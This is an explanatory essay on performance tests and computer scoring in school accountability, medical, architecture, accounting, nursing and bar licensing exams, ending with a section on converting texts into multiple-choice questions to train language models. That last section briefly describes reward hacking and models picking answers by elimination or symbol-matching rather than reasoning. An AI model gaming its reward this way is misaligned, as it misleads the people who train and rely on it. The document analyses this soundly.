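Performance tests were expensive even where politicians supported them. The economist Lawrence Picus estimated that KIRIS cost between $120 million and $254 million in 1995–96, according to a critical chapter published by the Hoover Institution. Kentucky had about 650,000 public-school pupils, so the cost was roughly $185 to $390 per pupil, including those in grades that weren't tested. The range is wide, probably because much of the cost was teachers' time, which is hard to price.

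The New Standards Project tried to get states to share the cost of developing tasks, and at its peak had signed up 17 states and six urban districts. Ho and Polikoff report that states resisted standards that weren't "home grown", and that the project apparently underestimated the time and money needed to make performance tests good enough for accountability.

Kentucky gave up KIRIS before federal law forced a decision. An expert panel concluded in 1995 that the state was trying to do "too much, too fast", and by 1997 Kentucky had removed mathematics portfolios from the high-school index. In 1998 the legislature replaced KIRIS with a system that gave multiple choice a larger role but kept some written work.

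Maryland kept its performance test longer. MSPAP took nine hours over a week, yet local officials had complained from the beginning that it didn't measure how well each pupil was doing across the whole curriculum, Education Week reported in 2002. The No Child Left Behind Act then required states to produce individual results and to test every pupil in reading and mathematics each year from grade 3 to grade 8, and once in high school. MSPAP covered only three grades. Maryland would have had to at least double the programme and redesign it to produce individual scores, so it switched to a cheaper, more conventional test. The state superintendent, Nancy Grasmick, called the change "the right transition to make" after ten years.

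The federal law didn't require multiple choice, but it made other formats harder to afford. In 2003 GAO's *Characteristics of Tests Will Influence Expenses*, a report by the audit agency of the US Congress, estimated what the required tests would cost the states by 2008:

| Type of test | Estimated cost to states |
|---|---|
| Multiple choice only | $1.9 billion |
| Each state's current mix of questions | $3.9 billion |
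| Both multiple-choice and open-ended questions in every state | $5.3 billion |

GAO put the federal money for these tests at $2.7 billion. That would have more than covered the cost if every state used only multiple choice, but only about 70% of the cost of the tests states already had, and about half the cost of adding open-ended questions everywhere. A state that wanted more written answers would have to pay the rest itself. According to Education Week, some in Congress cited GAO's report as proof that they were providing more than enough.

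The law also gave states little time to mark the tests, because officials had to identify failing schools early enough for parents to choose another one. GAO found in a later report, described by Education Week, that by 2009 some states were using more multiple-choice questions than when the law passed, because they could score them cheaply within the deadlines. Nineteen states had recently cut their testing budgets, and ten more expected to.

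The stakes rose at the same time. Schools had to move towards having 100% of their pupils proficient by 2014, including 100% of each large enough racial group, poor pupils, pupils with disabilities and those learning English. States found ways to soften this. Ho and Polikoff give the example of a school with 100 pupils, half of them proficient, and a target of 75%. A rule called Safe Harbor let the school pass if it cut the number of pupils below proficient by a tenth, so only five more pupils had to reach proficiency. California also allowed for chance, which reduced the number to two. Because so much depended on a few pupils near a cut score, a state had good reason to prefer tests whose scores it could easily defend.

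### Performance tasks since 2010

Performance tasks returned on a smaller scale with the Common Core, a set of standards in English and mathematics that most states adopted from 2010. Two groups of states, PARCC and Smarter Balanced, received federal money to build shared tests and promised longer tasks, such as reading several sources and writing an essay about them. Smarter Balanced reduced its plans to one performance task per subject before the tests began in 2015. After complaints about testing time in the first year, PARCC cut about 90 minutes from its tests and merged two testing periods into one. Both groups faced the same pressures that had weakened the programmes of the 1990s, although computers now did more of the delivery and marking.

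Congress replaced No Child Left Behind in 2015 with the Every Student Succeeds Act. The new law kept annual testing but limited federal sanctions mostly to the lowest-scoring 5% of schools and to high schools with low graduation rates, and it let states count measures other than test scores. WestEd's *Refining Statewide School Accountability Systems* (2025) reports that the current administration hadn't changed the law's provisions, but that it was unclear how strictly it would enforce them. Weaker enforcement would lower the stakes but wouldn't make written tests cheaper.

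States have been moving away from exams as a graduation requirement. In November 2024 Massachusetts voters ended the requirement to pass state tests for a high-school diploma. The same month, New York officials presented a plan to stop requiring the state's Regents exams from the 2027–28 school year and to give students more ways to show what they have learned. A group of New York public schools already excuses students from most of these exams and has them complete extended work instead, such as a research paper or an original experiment, which they defend before a panel. This is closer to Vermont's portfolios than to KIRIS, because the work is used to judge whether an individual student is ready to graduate, and nobody's bonus depends on how much the average score rises.

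## The physicians' licensing exam: simulated patients scored by computer

Thousands of doctors qualify each year, too many for a panel to question one at a time. American medical examiners have spent decades trying to test clinical judgement on that scale with simulated patients, first on paper and then on computers that also do the scoring.

### Patient management problems

The paper version, called a patient management problem, was in use by the 1960s. The candidate read about a patient, picked tests and treatments from a long list, and then dealt with any complications that followed. Examiners hoped this would test problem-solving as well as knowledge. The format also felt more like treating patients than ordinary multiple choice did.

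*Reliability, validity and efficiency of multiple choice question and patient management problem item formats* (Norcini, Swanson and colleagues, 1985) examined three years of the exams that certify American specialists in internal medicine. Between 7,000 and 8,000 doctors took them each year. Each case had 30 to 60 options, and a committee set the points for each option. An essential choice typically earned 10 points and a useful one 5. An unnecessary but harmless choice lost 2 points, a wasteful or somewhat dangerous one 6, and a dangerous one 12.

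These weights favoured thoroughness over judgement. Suppose a case has six essential options, eight useful ones and ten that are unnecessary but harmless. A doctor who orders only the six essential options gets 60 points. A doctor who orders all 24 gets 60 + 40 − 20, or 80. A candidate who knew that an option was harmless, but not whether it was useful, would gain on average by choosing it if the chance that it was useful was better than two in seven.

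A bigger problem was that a doctor's score on one case was a poor predictor of their score on the next. In 1980 the exam had 16 cases, which took six hours and had a reliability of 0.72. By the Spearman–Brown formula, that implies an average correlation between two cases of only about 0.14, so a score on one predicted about 2% of the variance in scores on another. Researchers call this case specificity. Schoolchildren's scores varied in a similar way from one science experiment to another. A doctor who handles heart failure expertly may know much less about kidney disease, and general problem-solving skill doesn't make up for the difference.

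The remedy is to use many cases, but candidates could finish fewer than three an hour, compared with about 30 ordinary multiple-choice questions. For four hours of testing, Norcini and colleagues calculated reliabilities of 0.63 to 0.70 for the patient management problems and 0.85 to 0.88 for multiple choice. Matching the reliability of four hours of multiple choice would have taken 11 to 14 hours of cases.

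The cases also measured much the same thing as multiple choice. The corrected correlations were 0.92, 0.86 and 0.93 in the three years. When Norcini and colleagues used both formats to predict how directors of training programmes had rated the doctors, the cases explained at most 2% of the variance in ratings beyond what multiple choice explained. The ratings may have been too crude to reveal a real difference. But the cases took four and a half to six hours of the exam and did not make its total score more reliable.

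Norcini and colleagues wondered whether the cases were just "glorified MCQs", since candidates could see every option. A simulation without a list of options might measure something new, but they expected each case to take longer, which would make case specificity an even bigger problem. An early computer simulation let doctors question a patient by typing ordinary English. *An evaluation of a computer simulation in the assessment of physician competence* (Norcini, Meskauskas and colleagues, 1986) found it as valid as the two written formats, but multiple choice was still the most reliable.

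### A patient on a clock

The National Board of Medical Examiners nevertheless developed a simulation without a list. In field tests in 1989 and 1990, described in *Scoring Computerized Patient Simulations*, candidates typed their orders and the computer matched them against the 3,000 actions it recognised. Its successor, the computer-based case simulation, is now part of Step 3 of the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), the last exam doctors with an MD take before they can practise unsupervised.

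USMLE's official demonstration, *Inside Step 3 CCS* (2022), goes through one case. A woman comes to the office on a Monday at 11 a.m. The doctor reads her history, ticks the parts of the body to examine, and types orders for blood tests and for fluid to be drawn from a joint. Nothing happens until the doctor moves a simulated clock forward, and the results arrive at different times.

The doctor sends her home with an appointment for day five, but before then a message arrives saying she feels worse. The doctor brings her back in, orders a knee X-ray and another blood test, and diagnoses rheumatoid arthritis. The doctor prescribes ibuprofen and methotrexate, and the patient improves. The demonstration covers the case's 17 simulated days in the length of a short video.

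The software recognises nearly 9,000 terms for more than 2,300 tests and treatments. Typing the first three letters of an order brings up a list of matches, but a doctor who hasn't thought of a test gets no hint that it exists. Doctors must order drugs by a specific name, so "antacid" isn't enough. They also can't turn the clock back, according to USMLE's *Step 3 Common Questions*.

The score depends on what the doctor did and when, not on how the patient fared, because patients can get worse despite ideal care or better despite poor care. A doctor might get a low score for failing to rule out a dangerous disease that the patient turned out not to have.

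The simulation leaves out much of a doctor's work. Candidates can't ask the patient questions, choose a dose or feel a swollen joint. But all candidates who take the same actions in the same order see the same patient. This wasn't true of the bedside oral exams of the past, because real patients differ and examiners asked different questions. However, a mistake in the program also affects every candidate in the same way.

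### Learning from ratings or writing rules

By the end of a case, the computer has logged every order and its simulated time. It would be very slow for experts to read and grade every log. *Scoring a Performance-Based Assessment by Modeling the Judgments of Experts* (Clauser, Subhiyah and colleagues, 1995) describes a method that needs experts to rate only a sample of the logs.

First, physicians classify the possible actions in a case, for example as beneficial, neutral or harmful. They then read a sample of logs and rate each performance as a whole. A regression produces a formula that weights the different kinds of action to match those ratings as closely as possible. The computer then counts the actions in the remaining candidates' logs and applies the formula. The simplest formulas used six or seven variables. Variables could be counts, or they could record whether the doctor ordered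 a chest X-ray in the first two hours or whether the antibiotic was a good choice.

The alternative is to ask the experts for their reasons and turn these into rules. A rule might cap the score at 3 for anyone who hasn't ordered a chest X-ray within four hours. Experts can read such a rule and object to it, whereas regression weights are hard for them to check.

Step 3 first used regression formulas for scoring and later switched to rules. Clauser, Margolis and Clauser review the research on both methods in *Issues in Simulation-Based Assessment*. Regression scores generally agree with human judges slightly better than the judges agree with one another. In a 1997 comparison on patient simulations, regression scores also agreed with experts' ratings better than rule-based scores did. By 2010 the difference had nearly disappeared, perhaps because researchers had become better at getting experts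 to explain their reasons.

Scores should agree with the experts who wrote the rules, and it also matters whether another panel would have written similar rules. When researchers fitted a formula to each independent panel's ratings of performances, the formulas gave very similar scores. But when independent panels wrote rules for the same cases, the scores were only moderately correlated. The panels may have disagreed about good care, or the interviews may have drawn out different parts of what they knew. Either way, a candidate's score depended partly on which experts the board invited.

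### One record, scored both ways

Suppose a man arrives with a fever and a new heart murmur, which suggests an infected heart valve. He is ill but stable. A good doctor takes blood cultures before starting antibiotics, because the drugs can stop bacteria from growing in the sample and so hide which ones are responsible. One candidate leaves this log:

| Simulated time | Order | Experts' classification |
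|---|---|---|
| 0:10 | Examine heart and lungs | Beneficial |
| 0:30 | Admit to hospital | Beneficial |
| 0:40 | Antibiotic into a vein | Beneficial |
| 1:00 | Kidney function test | Beneficial |
| 1:00 | Thyroid test | Neutral |
| 3:00 | Blood cultures | Beneficial |
| 3:00 | Ultrasound of the heart | Beneficial |
| 5:00 | Vitamin D test | Neutral |

Suppose the experts have rated a sample of logs from 1 to 9, and the regression gives this formula:

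score = 2 + 0.8 × beneficial − 0.1 × neutral − 1.2 × harmful

The candidate has six beneficial actions, two neutral and none harmful, so the score is 2 + 4.8 − 0.2, or 6.6.

Suppose another panel has written three rules. A log that includes blood cultures, an antibiotic and a heart ultrasound starts at 8. It can't score above 4 if the cultures came after the antibiotic or more than eight hours into the case. Each harmful action takes off 2 points. The candidate gave the antibiotic before taking the cultures, so the score is 4.

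The rules are probably closer to an expert's judgment of this log. The candidate ordered the right things but may have ruined the most important test, and counts of actions don't reflect their order. The designers could fix this by adding a variable to the formula that equals 1 only if the cultures came in time and before the antibiotic. Clauser, Margolis and Clauser describe a similar variable and note that many scoring systems combine rules and regression.

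A second candidate enters the same eight orders but takes the cultures at 8:10 and gives the antibiotic afterwards. The formula again gives 6.6, and the rules again give 4. This time the rules are too harsh, because ten minutes makes no difference to a stable patient. If the panel had chosen a limit of 12 hours, the rules would have given 8. A formula is less sensitive to such choices. If the ratings had produced a weight of 1.5 for harmful actions instead of 1.2, a log with one harmful action would have lost only 0.3 more points. This may partly explain why different panels' formulas agreed better than their rules.

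A third candidate orders almost everything, including the cultures and the antibiotic in the right sequence, and so takes nine beneficial actions, ten neutral and one harmful. The formula gives this candidate 7.0, slightly more than the 6.8 for a candidate who takes only the six beneficial actions, also in the right sequence. The rules give the third candidate 6 and the more selective one 8.

The formula's weakness here comes partly from its sample. If few of the logs that the experts rated contained ten needless tests, the regression had little evidence of how low a rating experts would give such a log. The weight of −0.1 might describe ordinary candidates well but be far too small for candidates who have learned to order every test. A formula fitted to the logs of people who weren't trying to exploit it can therefore become less accurate once people start trying.

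### How candidates adapt

USMLE warns candidates that unnecessary and excessive orders lower their score. A correct action may earn nothing if it comes too late or out of sequence. In some cases the best care is to do very little, and candidates who treat aggressively lose points. Orders such as advice on diet usually count for little or nothing unless especially relevant, so adding them to every case shouldn't help much.

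Candidates still prepare for the format. The test-preparation company UWorld sells more than 90 practice cases, with explanations that cover "scoring features, and clock management". In a forum thread, *USMLE CCS step 3 Tips and Tricks discussion*, one resident guesses that scoring depends mostly on taking critical actions and not on avoiding inefficiency. Another compares the software to a game that people get better at with practice, and says a general set of orders can turn up clues. These remarks are some candidates' opinions and don't establish which strategies work.

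There is better evidence that familiarity matters. Each candidate gets the Step 3 cases in a random order. According to a 2011 study cited by Clauser, Margolis and Clauser, average scores rose over the first few cases while the time candidates took fell. Their medical ability can't have improved in an hour or two, so some of the early scores must have reflected inexperience with the software or poor pacing. USMLE says that people who haven't practised are likely to be at a disadvantage.

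Candidates adapted to the scoring most clearly in a related exam, Step 2 Clinical Skills, in which they met actors trained to play patients. Part of the score came from a checklist, with a point for each important piece of information they got from the patient. Candidates memorized long lists of questions and asked as many as time allowed, and published study guides encouraged this. A good doctor asks questions to test ideas about what might be wrong, so the checklist rewarded a different skill.

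The examiners dropped the checklist and began to score the history that candidates wrote after each encounter, to reward them for picking out the information that supports a diagnosis. Clauser, Margolis and Clauser don't report whether candidates then questioned patients better. Candidates could in principle learn what a high-scoring note looks like.

Two of these researchers also asked people to think aloud while using a simulation for writing hospital admission orders. Several participants said they could easily use it but would need to know how it was scored, because that would determine what they did. The simulation was meant to show how candidates would treat real hospital patients, but even a realistic task may give a misleading picture if they act differently once they know the scoring.

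### What the extra hours buy

Simulations are an inefficient way to get precise scores. Developing each case and its scoring takes experts many hours, and candidates remember cases well enough that reusing them is risky. Scoring methods that work across many cases take less work to develop but match experts' judgments less closely. Clauser, Margolis and Clauser also cite a 2003 study by Jodoin in which multiple-choice questions gave more than twice as much information per minute as more elaborate computer-based questions.

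Even so, a 2002 analysis of Step 3 found that devoting a substantial amount of testing time to simulations could be useful, which wasn't true for a much shorter exam. Step 3 had 480 multiple-choice questions when the chapter was written, and adding a few dozen more to such a long test hardly improves its precision.

A rough calculation shows how the length of the exam can reverse the answer. Suppose that four hours of multiple choice has a reliability of 0.86 and four hours of simulations has 0.67, about the same as the old patient management problems. Suppose too that the abilities they measure correlate at 0.90 and that the board cares equally about both. The figures below are correlations between the exam score and the average of the two true abilities, assuming the board weights the two parts to make that correlation as high as possible.

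| Length of exam | Multiple choice only | A third of the time on simulations |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 0.904 | 0.896 |
| 12 hours | 0.949 | 0.956 |

On the short exam, simulations add less than the multiple-choice questions they replace. On the long one, eight hours of multiple choice already measures one ability very precisely, so the board gains more from a noisy measure of the ability that simulations test than from more multiple choice. Both differences are small, and a board could reasonably ignore them if simulations cost much more.

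This argument for simulations depends on their measuring something that multiple choice misses. The old written cases measured little that multiple choice didn't, but they listed the options. Typing orders without a list and deciding when to see a patient again seem more likely to draw on a separate skill. Clauser, Margolis and Clauser warn that people often defend simulations because they look realistic. Evidence that simulation scores predict how doctors perform at work would be better, but Clauser and colleagues note that few studies have tested this.

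### The exam today, and the end of the live version

Step 3 takes two days. It has 412 multiple-choice questions and 13 or 14 case simulations, each limited to 10 or 20 minutes (USMLE, 2026). New software introduced in 2026 divides the multiple-choice questions into shorter blocks, but the number of questions and cases stayed the same. A 20-minute case takes as long as about 13 multiple-choice questions. An older version, described in West Virginia University's *general information for usmle step3*, had nine cases of up to 25 minutes each. Case specificity is a good reason to prefer more, shorter cases.

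USMLE suspended Step 2 Clinical Skills, the exam with actors, in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and promised an "appreciably better" version within 12 to 18 months. In January 2021 it dropped that plan and ended the exam, citing its progress on the new version and rapid changes in medical education, practice and technology (USMLE, 2021).

Two officials gave more detail in a podcast, *A Conversation about Discontinuing USMLE Step 2 Clinical Skills* (2021). Candidates had long complained about the fee and the need to travel to one of only six cities. An online version would have removed the travel, but the organisers worried about unreliable connections, remote supervision and equal access. David Johnson of the Federation of State Medical Boards said no single factor had decided the matter, and mentioned the pandemic, the cost and perceptions of the exam's value. Neither official blamed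 unreliable scores or rehearsed performances.

Some evidence suggested that the exam measured something useful. In a 2013 study cited by Clauser, Margolis and Clauser, candidates' communication scores had a weak but statistically significant relationship with their supervisors' later ratings of their communication at work. Neither measure was very reliable, which may have made the relationship look weaker than it was.

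According to the announcement, the Step 3 simulations and the Step 1 questions about communication would still assess some of the same skills but were "not a replacement". USMLE says the simulations don't measure skills that require human interaction, such as taking a history, examining a patient or giving emotional support.

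## The architects' licensing exam: drawings scored by computer

A floor plan is harder for a computer to score than the list of orders from a simulated patient case, because two architects can solve the same problem with quite different drawings. From 1997, candidates taking the Architect Registration Examination (ARE) drew plans on a screen, and a program scored them. The National Council of Architectural Registration Boards (NCARB), which develops the exam for licensing boards across the United States, dropped the drawings from the fifth version. They remained in the fourth version until it ended in 2018.

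The computer-scored exam replaced a very expensive paper one. Candidates spent 12 hours designing a building and another two and three-quarter hours on site problems, according to *Computer-based simulation examination of architectural practice* (Braun, Brittingham and colleagues, 2000), a patent held by the testing organisation ETS. Twice a year, more than a hundred architects met for three days to give each building design an overall grade, and nearly 70 more graded the site problems. Candidates waited many weeks for results. NCARB hired ETS in 1991 to turn this into an exam that a computer could run and score, according to *Architectural Simulations* (Bejar and Braun, 1999).

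### Drawing from a menu

ETS split the work into short design problems called vignettes, such as laying out a car park, a roof or a wheelchair ramp. In one, the candidate gets an empty space of 320 to 430 square feet beside a corridor and must fit one to three toilet rooms, with 9 to 12 plumbing fixtures, into it. At least one room must suit wheelchair users, and people in the corridor shouldn't be able to see inside.

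Candidates draw the walls and choose toilets, basins and doors from a menu. The software stores each one as an object with a known size and position, so the scoring program doesn't need to identify a toilet from its lines. Objects snap to a two-inch grid, fixtures turn 90 degrees at a time, and door widths go up in steps of four inches. Candidates can also sketch freely, but the program doesn't score the sketches. Some vignettes have a tool that shows overlapping objects in pink, so that people who are clumsy with a mouse can correct their mistakes.

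Braun and colleagues write that most of these problems have an infinite number of equally valid solutions. On a two-inch grid the number is finite but still far too large for an answer key. The designers removed freedom where it made scoring difficult. For example, a vignette on lighting and ventilation originally let candidates use either one or two air supplies, but the designers dropped this choice after trials showed that it caused problems. The program also ignored beauty, as the paper exam had, since both concentrated on safe and competent design.

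### From inches to a verdict

The program starts by measuring features of the drawing. Some measurements take a lot of geometry, such as whether a wheelchair can reach a telephone and turn around, or whether a new building will cast a shadow on its neighbours. The program then rates each feature acceptable, indeterminate or unacceptable. Some errors, such as leaving out a required element, can make the whole solution fail. Architects set the thresholds by judgement and adjusted them as data came in.

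The patent illustrates the method with a hypothetical bathroom. These are its rules for the toilet:

| Feature | Acceptable | Indeterminate | Unacceptable | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between the toilet's back and a wall with plumbing | Under 3 inches | 3 to 6 inches, or up to 1 inch into the wall | Anything else | 1 |
| Distance from the toilet's centre line to the nearest object at the side | 15 inches or more | 14 to 15 inches | Under 14 inches | 1 |
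| Clear space in front | 29 inches or more | Not used | Under 29 inches | 2 |

In one sample solution, the toilet stands against a wall without plumbing and has too little space in front of it. The space in front counts double, so the toilet gets three unacceptable ratings and fails.

The program then combines the ratings for the toilet, basin and bathtub into one rating for the fixtures. In the patent's example, this rating is acceptable only if all three are acceptable. If one is indeterminate and the other two are acceptable, the result is indeterminate, and every other combination is unacceptable. A final table combines the fixtures rating with those for the cabinets, accessories, lights and completeness of the plan to give the overall result.

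A regression formula like those once used for the medical cases would let well-placed lights make up for a badly placed toilet. A hierarchy of rules can prevent that, which suits an exam about public safety, since good lighting doesn't help someone who can't get a wheelchair through the door. But strict rules magnify small slips. Suppose a competent candidate has a 90% chance of an acceptable rating on each of the three fixtures, an 8% chance of an indeterminate one and a 2% chance of an unacceptable one, and the ratings are independent. The fixtures together will be acceptable only 73% of the time and unacceptable nearly 8% of the time. The designers can compensate by loosening the rules further up the hierarchy, but then some drawings with serious faults may pass.

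### What the experts and the program disagreed about

ETS collected human scores in a national field test to check the program (Bejar, Miller and colleagues, 1999, *Descriptive Analyses of Data from the NCARB National Field Test*). In the most informative comparison, experienced graders gave overall scores to 3,613 solutions that the program had also scored, and the two sets of scores corresponded closely (Williamson, Bejar and Hone, 1999, *'Mental Model' Comparison of Automated and Human Scoring*).

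The researchers then had the graders look again at solutions they had scored differently from the program, and showed them the reasons for its scores. This review reduced or eliminated slightly more than half of the disagreements. Williamson and colleagues traced the disagreements to six sources: subjective criteria, objective criteria, tolerances and weights, details, how the candidate had interpreted the task, and "unjustified".

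Disagreements like these can expose weaknesses in either the graders or the program. A grader looking over a whole plan can easily miss that a toilet has 28 inches of clear space in front instead of 29, while a program that measures every gap will catch it. But the grader may think an inch hardly matters in an otherwise sensible plan. A grader can also notice that a candidate read an ambiguous instruction in an unintended way and solved that version of the problem well. The program can't recognize this unless someone foresaw the misreading.

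Human scores contain chance errors, and choosing the drawings with the biggest disagreements tends to pick out those where the errors were large. A second look would probably have closed part of the gap even if nobody had shown the graders the program's reasons, so the review doesn't show that the program was right in half of the disputed cases. The graders didn't simply defer to the program, though, since how far its reasons persuaded them depended on the kind of disagreement. The review covered only drawings on which the graders and the program differed, so it couldn't reveal mistakes they shared.

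Checking a scoring program this way takes a lot of experts' time. In *Automated Tools for Subject Matter Expert Evaluation of Automated Scoring*, Williamson, Bejar and Sax (2004) used classification trees, which sort cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, to find the parts of a solution that made human and computer scores differ. The same method could pick out drawings for a person to check. Williamson and his colleagues found the method promising but unproven.

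### Why NCARB dropped the vignettes

NCARB announced in December 2013 that new question types would replace the vignettes. Its director of examination, Jared Zurn, said the latest testing methods would bring the exam closer to modern practice, according to the trade magazine retrofit (2016). The fifth version came out in November 2016, and candidates could still take the fourth until June 30, 2018. The magazine Architect reported that the new version took 25.5 hours in total, down from 33.5.

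The software was also out of date. The 1990s patent describes computers running Windows 3.1 or Windows 95 with eight megabytes of memory. *ARE Changes Coming the Summer* (2013), a notice from AIA Virginia, the state's architects' association, says the practice program still ran only on 32-bit systems, so NCARB was testing a cloud service for people with Macs or newer versions of Windows. NCARB's *Online Proctoring Fact Sheet* (2022) says advances in technology in 2016 allowed a web-based exam that test centres around the world could deliver.

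NCARB's stated reasons were therefore practice, time and technology, not inaccurate scores. The appeal to modern practice makes sense, even though architects spend more time drawing than answering questions. Few architects in 2016 drew with anything like the vignette software, so some of what candidates had to learn for the exam was useless afterwards.

### Clicking on a drawing

Two of the new question types use drawings. In a "hotspot" question, the candidate clicks on the right place in an image, and in a "drag-and-place" question, they move given elements into position. A hotspot question could show a finished toilet room and require the candidate to click on the fixture that blocks a wheelchair. The candidate has to recognise the fault, but doesn't have to avoid it while finding room for eleven other fixtures. Case studies contain several documents about a project and a series of questions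 about them.

NCARB's *ARE 5.0 Guidelines* (2024) say that questions requiring candidates to "create" aren't appropriate for judging whether a newly licensed architect is competent. This choice of what to measure makes the loss of the drawings look smaller than it is. A better defence of dropping them is that candidates also need education and work experience, so teachers and employers have usually seen them draw. But teachers and employers don't all apply the same standard, which is one reason to have a national exam.

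The scoring changed too. Every question is now worth one point, with no partial credit, and the points are added up across a whole division of the exam. A candidate could in principle miss every question on wheelchair access and still pass by doing well elsewhere, whereas a plan drawn for a vignette could fail because of one serious fault. But a division with at least 80 questions can cover far more of an architect's work than a few drawings can.

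Single questions are also easier to check than a hierarchy of rules. NCARB has 5 to 10 architects review each question for "inarguable correctness", then tests it unscored for about a year. This protects candidates from bad questions, but it also excludes the many design problems on which good architects reasonably disagree.

In February 2024 NCARB constrained the exam further by retiring questions that asked candidates to type in a number, according to the architecture site Archinect. Candidates still do calculations, but they now answer in one of the remaining formats, which AIA Virginia lists as multiple choice, check-all-that-apply, hotspot and drag-and-place. A candidate who calculates a number that isn't among the options now knows it is wrong, as did the students who solved SAT problems with options.

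### Accountants, nurses and lawyers

The American exam for certified public accountants has included simulations since it moved to computers in 2004. A candidate might read invoices, emails and a bank statement, then correct a company's accounts by typing amounts into a table and choosing entries from lists. A computer scores the answers and gives partial credit. The simulations carry half the marks in most sections. Limiting answers to forms a computer can score leaves out less of the job than it does in architecture, because an accountant's work often ends in a figure in a table. But it does leave out explaining the figure to a client, and the exam dropped its short written memos at the end of 2023.

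Pass rates are weak evidence of how well the simulations work. In 2024, about 40% of candidates passed the section on financial accounting and nearly three quarters passed the optional one on tax planning, though simulations carried half the marks in both. The gap may have nothing to do with format, because the sections cover different material and candidates choose whether to take the one on tax planning.

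The nurses' licensing exam, the NCLEX, added case studies on clinical judgement in April 2023. Each has six questions about one patient, from noticing which signs matter to judging whether the treatment worked. Nurses highlight text, fill in grids and choose from lists, and a computer does all the scoring. On some questions, nurses gain a point for each right choice and lose one for each wrong choice, with a minimum score of zero. If four of eight options are right, a nurse who ticks all eight scores zero. The old paper cases for doctors could reward those who ordered everything.

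The pass rate for US-educated candidates taking the registered nurses' exam for the first time rose from about 80% in 2022 to 89% in 2023 and 91% in 2024, with the same passing standard. Nursing schools had spent years preparing for the new questions, so their students may have learned better judgement or just become familiar with the format. The recovery from pandemic teaching could also explain part of the rise. Supervisors' ratings of new nurses from before and after the change would be more informative than pass rates.

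NextGen, the new bar exam for lawyers, keeps the most open-ended tasks of the three. Its developer, the National Conference of Bar Examiners, scheduled it to begin in a first group of states and territories in July 2026. It takes nine hours, three fewer than the exam it replaces. Candidates answer multiple-choice and short written questions and do longer tasks, such as writing a memo from a file of facts and legal sources. A computer scores the multiple-choice questions, and people grade the writing.

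The developer tested questions on several thousand law students and recent graduates before the launch. Such trials can identify confusing questions and show how consistently people grade the answers. They are less useful for predicting how candidates will prepare, because nobody's licence depends on a trial.

All four exams restrict at least some answers so that a program can score them, and lose something by doing so. How much that matters depends on the job. A correct figure in a company's accounts is useful whether the accountant typed it into a box or wrote it in a letter. Choosing the right treatment from a list is only part of nursing, since nurses at work have to think of the options themselves. The architects' exam lost the most, because a large part of designing a building is fitting everything into one plan, and a candidate can answer questions about each part correctly without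 being able to do that.

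## Turning open-ended text into multiple-choice questions to train language models

Developers of language models are running out of useful training problems, so they have begun turning text that wasn't written as a test into questions that a program can score.

In a common form of RLVR, each attempt's score is its reward minus the average reward for all attempts at the same problem. If 4 of 16 attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25, so the right attempts score +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. If all 16 are right, or all 16 wrong, every attempt scores 0 and the model learns nothing from that problem. Problems therefore stop being useful once the model has improved enough to solve them every time. In *Golden Goose*, Lu, Acuna and colleagues (2026) examined a small, 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already trained for over 20,000 GPU-hours. Only about a quarter of its 136,000 training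 problems still produced a mix of right and wrong attempts.

### Hiding a step in a solution

Proofs on mathematics forums, explanations in textbooks and code without tests contain plenty of reasoning, but a program can't check a model's attempt to write something similar. Golden Goose, a method from the chip company NVIDIA, turns such texts into multiple-choice questions. OpenAI's GPT-5 picks several consecutive steps that matter to the solution and replaces them with a gap. The removed passage becomes the correct option, and GPT-5 writes wrong options of similar length and style. The model being trained gets the text with the gap and the shuffled options, reasons through the question and earns a reward if it picks the removed passage. The researchers made more than 700,000 questions this way.

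One example from Lu and colleagues uses a chemistry textbook question about what happens when ammonia is added to copper sulphate solution. The textbook's answer explains that ammonia acts as a weak base and generates hydroxide ions (OH⁻). A gap replaces the next step, NH₃ + H₂O ⇌ NH₄⁺ + OH⁻, and the text resumes with a reaction between hydroxide and copper. One distractor ends in O²⁻ instead, and another has ammonia giving off an electron. Of the four options printed in the paper, only the correct one produces hydroxide, which the text before the gap already mentions, so a model could find it by matching symbols, with very little chemistry.

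Their programming example has a different flaw. A user's program crashes because it doesn't reserve memory properly for a table of integers, and the gap covers the line that reserves memory for each row. One of the "wrong" options reserves room for five pointers instead of five integers. That is poor style, but the program would still run, because a pointer takes up at least as much room as an integer on an ordinary computer.

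Two examples aren't enough to tell how common such flaws are. An exam board would look for them by having experts review each question and trying it out on candidates. Lu's team judged the questions made from forums, textbooks and code good enough to use without further processing. For messier web pages about cybersecurity, they first had GPT-5 extract or summarise a useful passage, and then dropped questions that the model being trained got right in all 16 attempts.

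### The number of options as a difficulty setting

The obvious alternative is to leave out the options, have the model write the missing steps, and have another model check whether they match the original. Lu's team tried this with their mathematics questions, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model failed every attempt at more than 83% of them. Much of this was because the model didn't follow instructions and tended to solve the whole problem from scratch instead of filling the gap, so the figure doesn't show how many of the missing steps were too hard for it.

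With three options, most questions became too easy. The model eliminated options by finding faults in them, much as students do on the SAT, without working out the missing step. With nine options, elimination worked less well because the model's reasoning was limited in length. The model then answered over 70% of the questions correctly on some attempts and incorrectly on others, which the training algorithm needs.

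However, guessing also produces a mix of right and wrong attempts. A model that picks blindly among nine options has an 85% chance of being right at least once in 16 attempts (1 − (8/9)¹⁶), and almost no chance of being right every time. So a question that is far too hard can look usefully difficult. When a guess succeeds, the algorithm also reinforces whatever bad reasoning led to it. These accidents should partly cancel over many questions, but they add noise. The 70% figure shows that the questions can produce a training signal, but later tests have to show whether the signal is useful.

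*GoLongRL* (2026) used multiple choice for most of its synthetic questions about long documents, because a model can write such questions reliably and a program can check the answers. *Pistis Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model that reasons about images, instead removed the options from multiple-choice science and mathematics problems to reduce reward hacking, where a model learns to earn the reward without doing the intended task. This was possible because the problems had short answers that a program could still match, which the missing middle of a proof rarely has.

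### What the small model gained

Lu's team gave the 1.5-billion-parameter model another 1,100 GPU-hours of training, either on its old problems alone or with the new questions added. These are its gains in percentage points:

| Subject | Old problems only | With Golden Goose questions |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.63 | 2.71 |
| Coding | 0.95 | 2.12 |
| Science | 0.13 | 3.48 |

Most of the 15 benchmarks weren't multiple choice, so the model's improvement wasn't limited to multiple-choice questions. But all 15 had answers a program could check, such as a number or code that passes tests. The results don't show whether the model also became better at writing a proof or explaining a reaction, as the original texts did.

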